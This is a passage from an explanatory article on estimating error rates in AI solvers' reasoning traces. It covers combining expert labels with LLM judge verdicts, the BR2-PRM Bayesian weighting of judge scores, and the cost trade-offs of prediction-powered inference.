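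Experts can fix this by also labelling a random sample of the undisputed traces. Suppose they label 100 of each kind and find errors in 50 disputed traces and 10 undisputed ones. If each labelled disputed trace represents two traces and each undisputed one represents eight, the estimated error rate is (50 × 2 + 10 × 8) ÷ 1,000, or 18 percent. If they label no undisputed traces, reweighting can't correct the estimate, because nothing in the sample represents the errors that both judges missed.

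Leaving difficult traces out of the results has a similar effect. Dorner and colleagues point out that letting a judge abstain when its confidence is low can bias the evaluation if the judge abstains more often on traces that a particular solver gets wrong. Many of that solver's errors would then go uncounted, and it would look better than it is.

### Weighting a judge by its measured reliability

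A gold set can also help a judge choose between solutions. Chan and colleagues had judges score each solution from 1 to 5 on each of the nine error types in PRMBench-V. Averaging these scores, the simplest way to combine them, gives a judge's unreliable scores on misread images as much influence as its more reliable scores on other errors.

Their method, BR2-PRM (Bayesian Rater Reliability Process Reward Model), replaces each score with a probability. On solutions with known errors, it counts how often the judge gives each score when an error is present and when it is absent. It starts every count slightly above zero, so that a score the judge has never given before doesn't seem impossible. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a new solution is free of that error:

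P(no error, given the score) = P(score, given no error) × P(no error) ÷ P(score)

Suppose 30 percent of solutions misread the image, and the judge gives a 4 to 60 percent of the solutions without this error and 40 percent of those with it. A 4 then raises the probability that a solution doesn't have the error from 70 to only 78 percent. Suppose the judge also gives a 4 to 80 percent of the solutions without another, equally common error and 10 percent of those with it. For that error, a 4 raises the probability from 70 to 95 percent. BR2-PRM multiplies the nine probabilities and picks the solution with the highest product.

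On MMK12 problems, this method improved the accuracy of the chosen solutions by up to 4.8 percent over simple averaging, and by 1.2 to 1.8 percent over the simpler method of weighting each error type by the judge's benchmark score. These gains are useful because they require no new verdicts, but they may be smaller on unfamiliar problems, since MMK12 also supplied many of the questions in PRMBench-V.

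Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the error types are independent, but a misread diagram can easily cause a contradiction later in the solution. PRMBench-V has nearly equal numbers of each type of inserted error, while a real solver may misread images far more often than it uses circular reasoning. A project with its own gold set could instead count the judge's scores on real errors, if its experts record the type of each error.

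### What $10,000 buys

Suppose 30 percent of one solver's 10,000 traces contain an error, and a team has $10,000 to estimate that share. As in the earlier examples, an expert label costs $16.67 per trace and a judge's verdict costs 4.6 cents. The judge flags 60 percent of flawed traces and 10 percent of sound ones. Counting whole traces avoids the issue of dependent steps, as long as each trace answers a different problem.

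| Plan | Expert labels | Judge verdicts | Expected estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 600 | 0 | 30% | ±3.7 points |
| Judge only | 0 | 10,000 | 25% | ±0.8 points |
| Both, with the Rogan–Gladen correction | 572 | 10,000 | 30% | ±6.3 points |
| Both, with prediction-powered inference | 572 | 10,000 | 30% | ±3.2 points |

Using only the judge costs $460 and gives the narrowest margin of error, but that margin is centered on the wrong number. Spending the other $9,540 on more verdicts wouldn't move the estimate closer to 30 percent.

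Prediction-powered inference gives the best result. Matching the precision it gets from 572 expert labels would take 777 labels without a judge, at a cost of about $12,950. The judge is therefore worth nearly $3,000 to this team, but setting it up would take a week of an engineer's time, which costs $4,000. It would pay off if the team already had a working judge or planned to reuse this one.

The result depends heavily on the quality of the judge. With a judge that catches 90 percent of flawed traces and passes 95 percent of sound ones, the 572 labels would be as informative as about 1,760 labels alone, with a margin of 2.1 points. With a judge that catches half of the flawed traces and passes 80 percent of the sound ones, they would be equivalent to about 626, hardly more than the 600 labels the team could buy without a judge.

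The price of an expert label also affects whether a judge is worth using. At 50 cents a trace, the team could have people label all 10,000 traces for $5,000 and wouldn't need a judge. At $250 a trace, the estimated price of labeling the olympiad-level solutions in *Hard2Verify*, $10,000 buys 40 labels and gives a margin of about 14 points. Adding the original judge leaves money for 38 labels and narrows the margin to about 12 points. Both margins are rough because there are so few labels.

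Comparing solvers takes even more labels. If ten solvers had each written 1,000 of the traces, the team could afford 57 expert labels per solver alongside the judge, giving a margin of about 10 points for each. It would be better to rank solvers by the judge's verdicts when they are so far apart that no plausible difference in the judge's sensitivity could reverse their order, and to use expert labels only for close pairs. But even if the team spent the whole $10,000 on two solvers with 5,000 traces each, the margin on the difference would be about 6.4 points, too wide to confirm a five-point gap like the one between solvers A and B.
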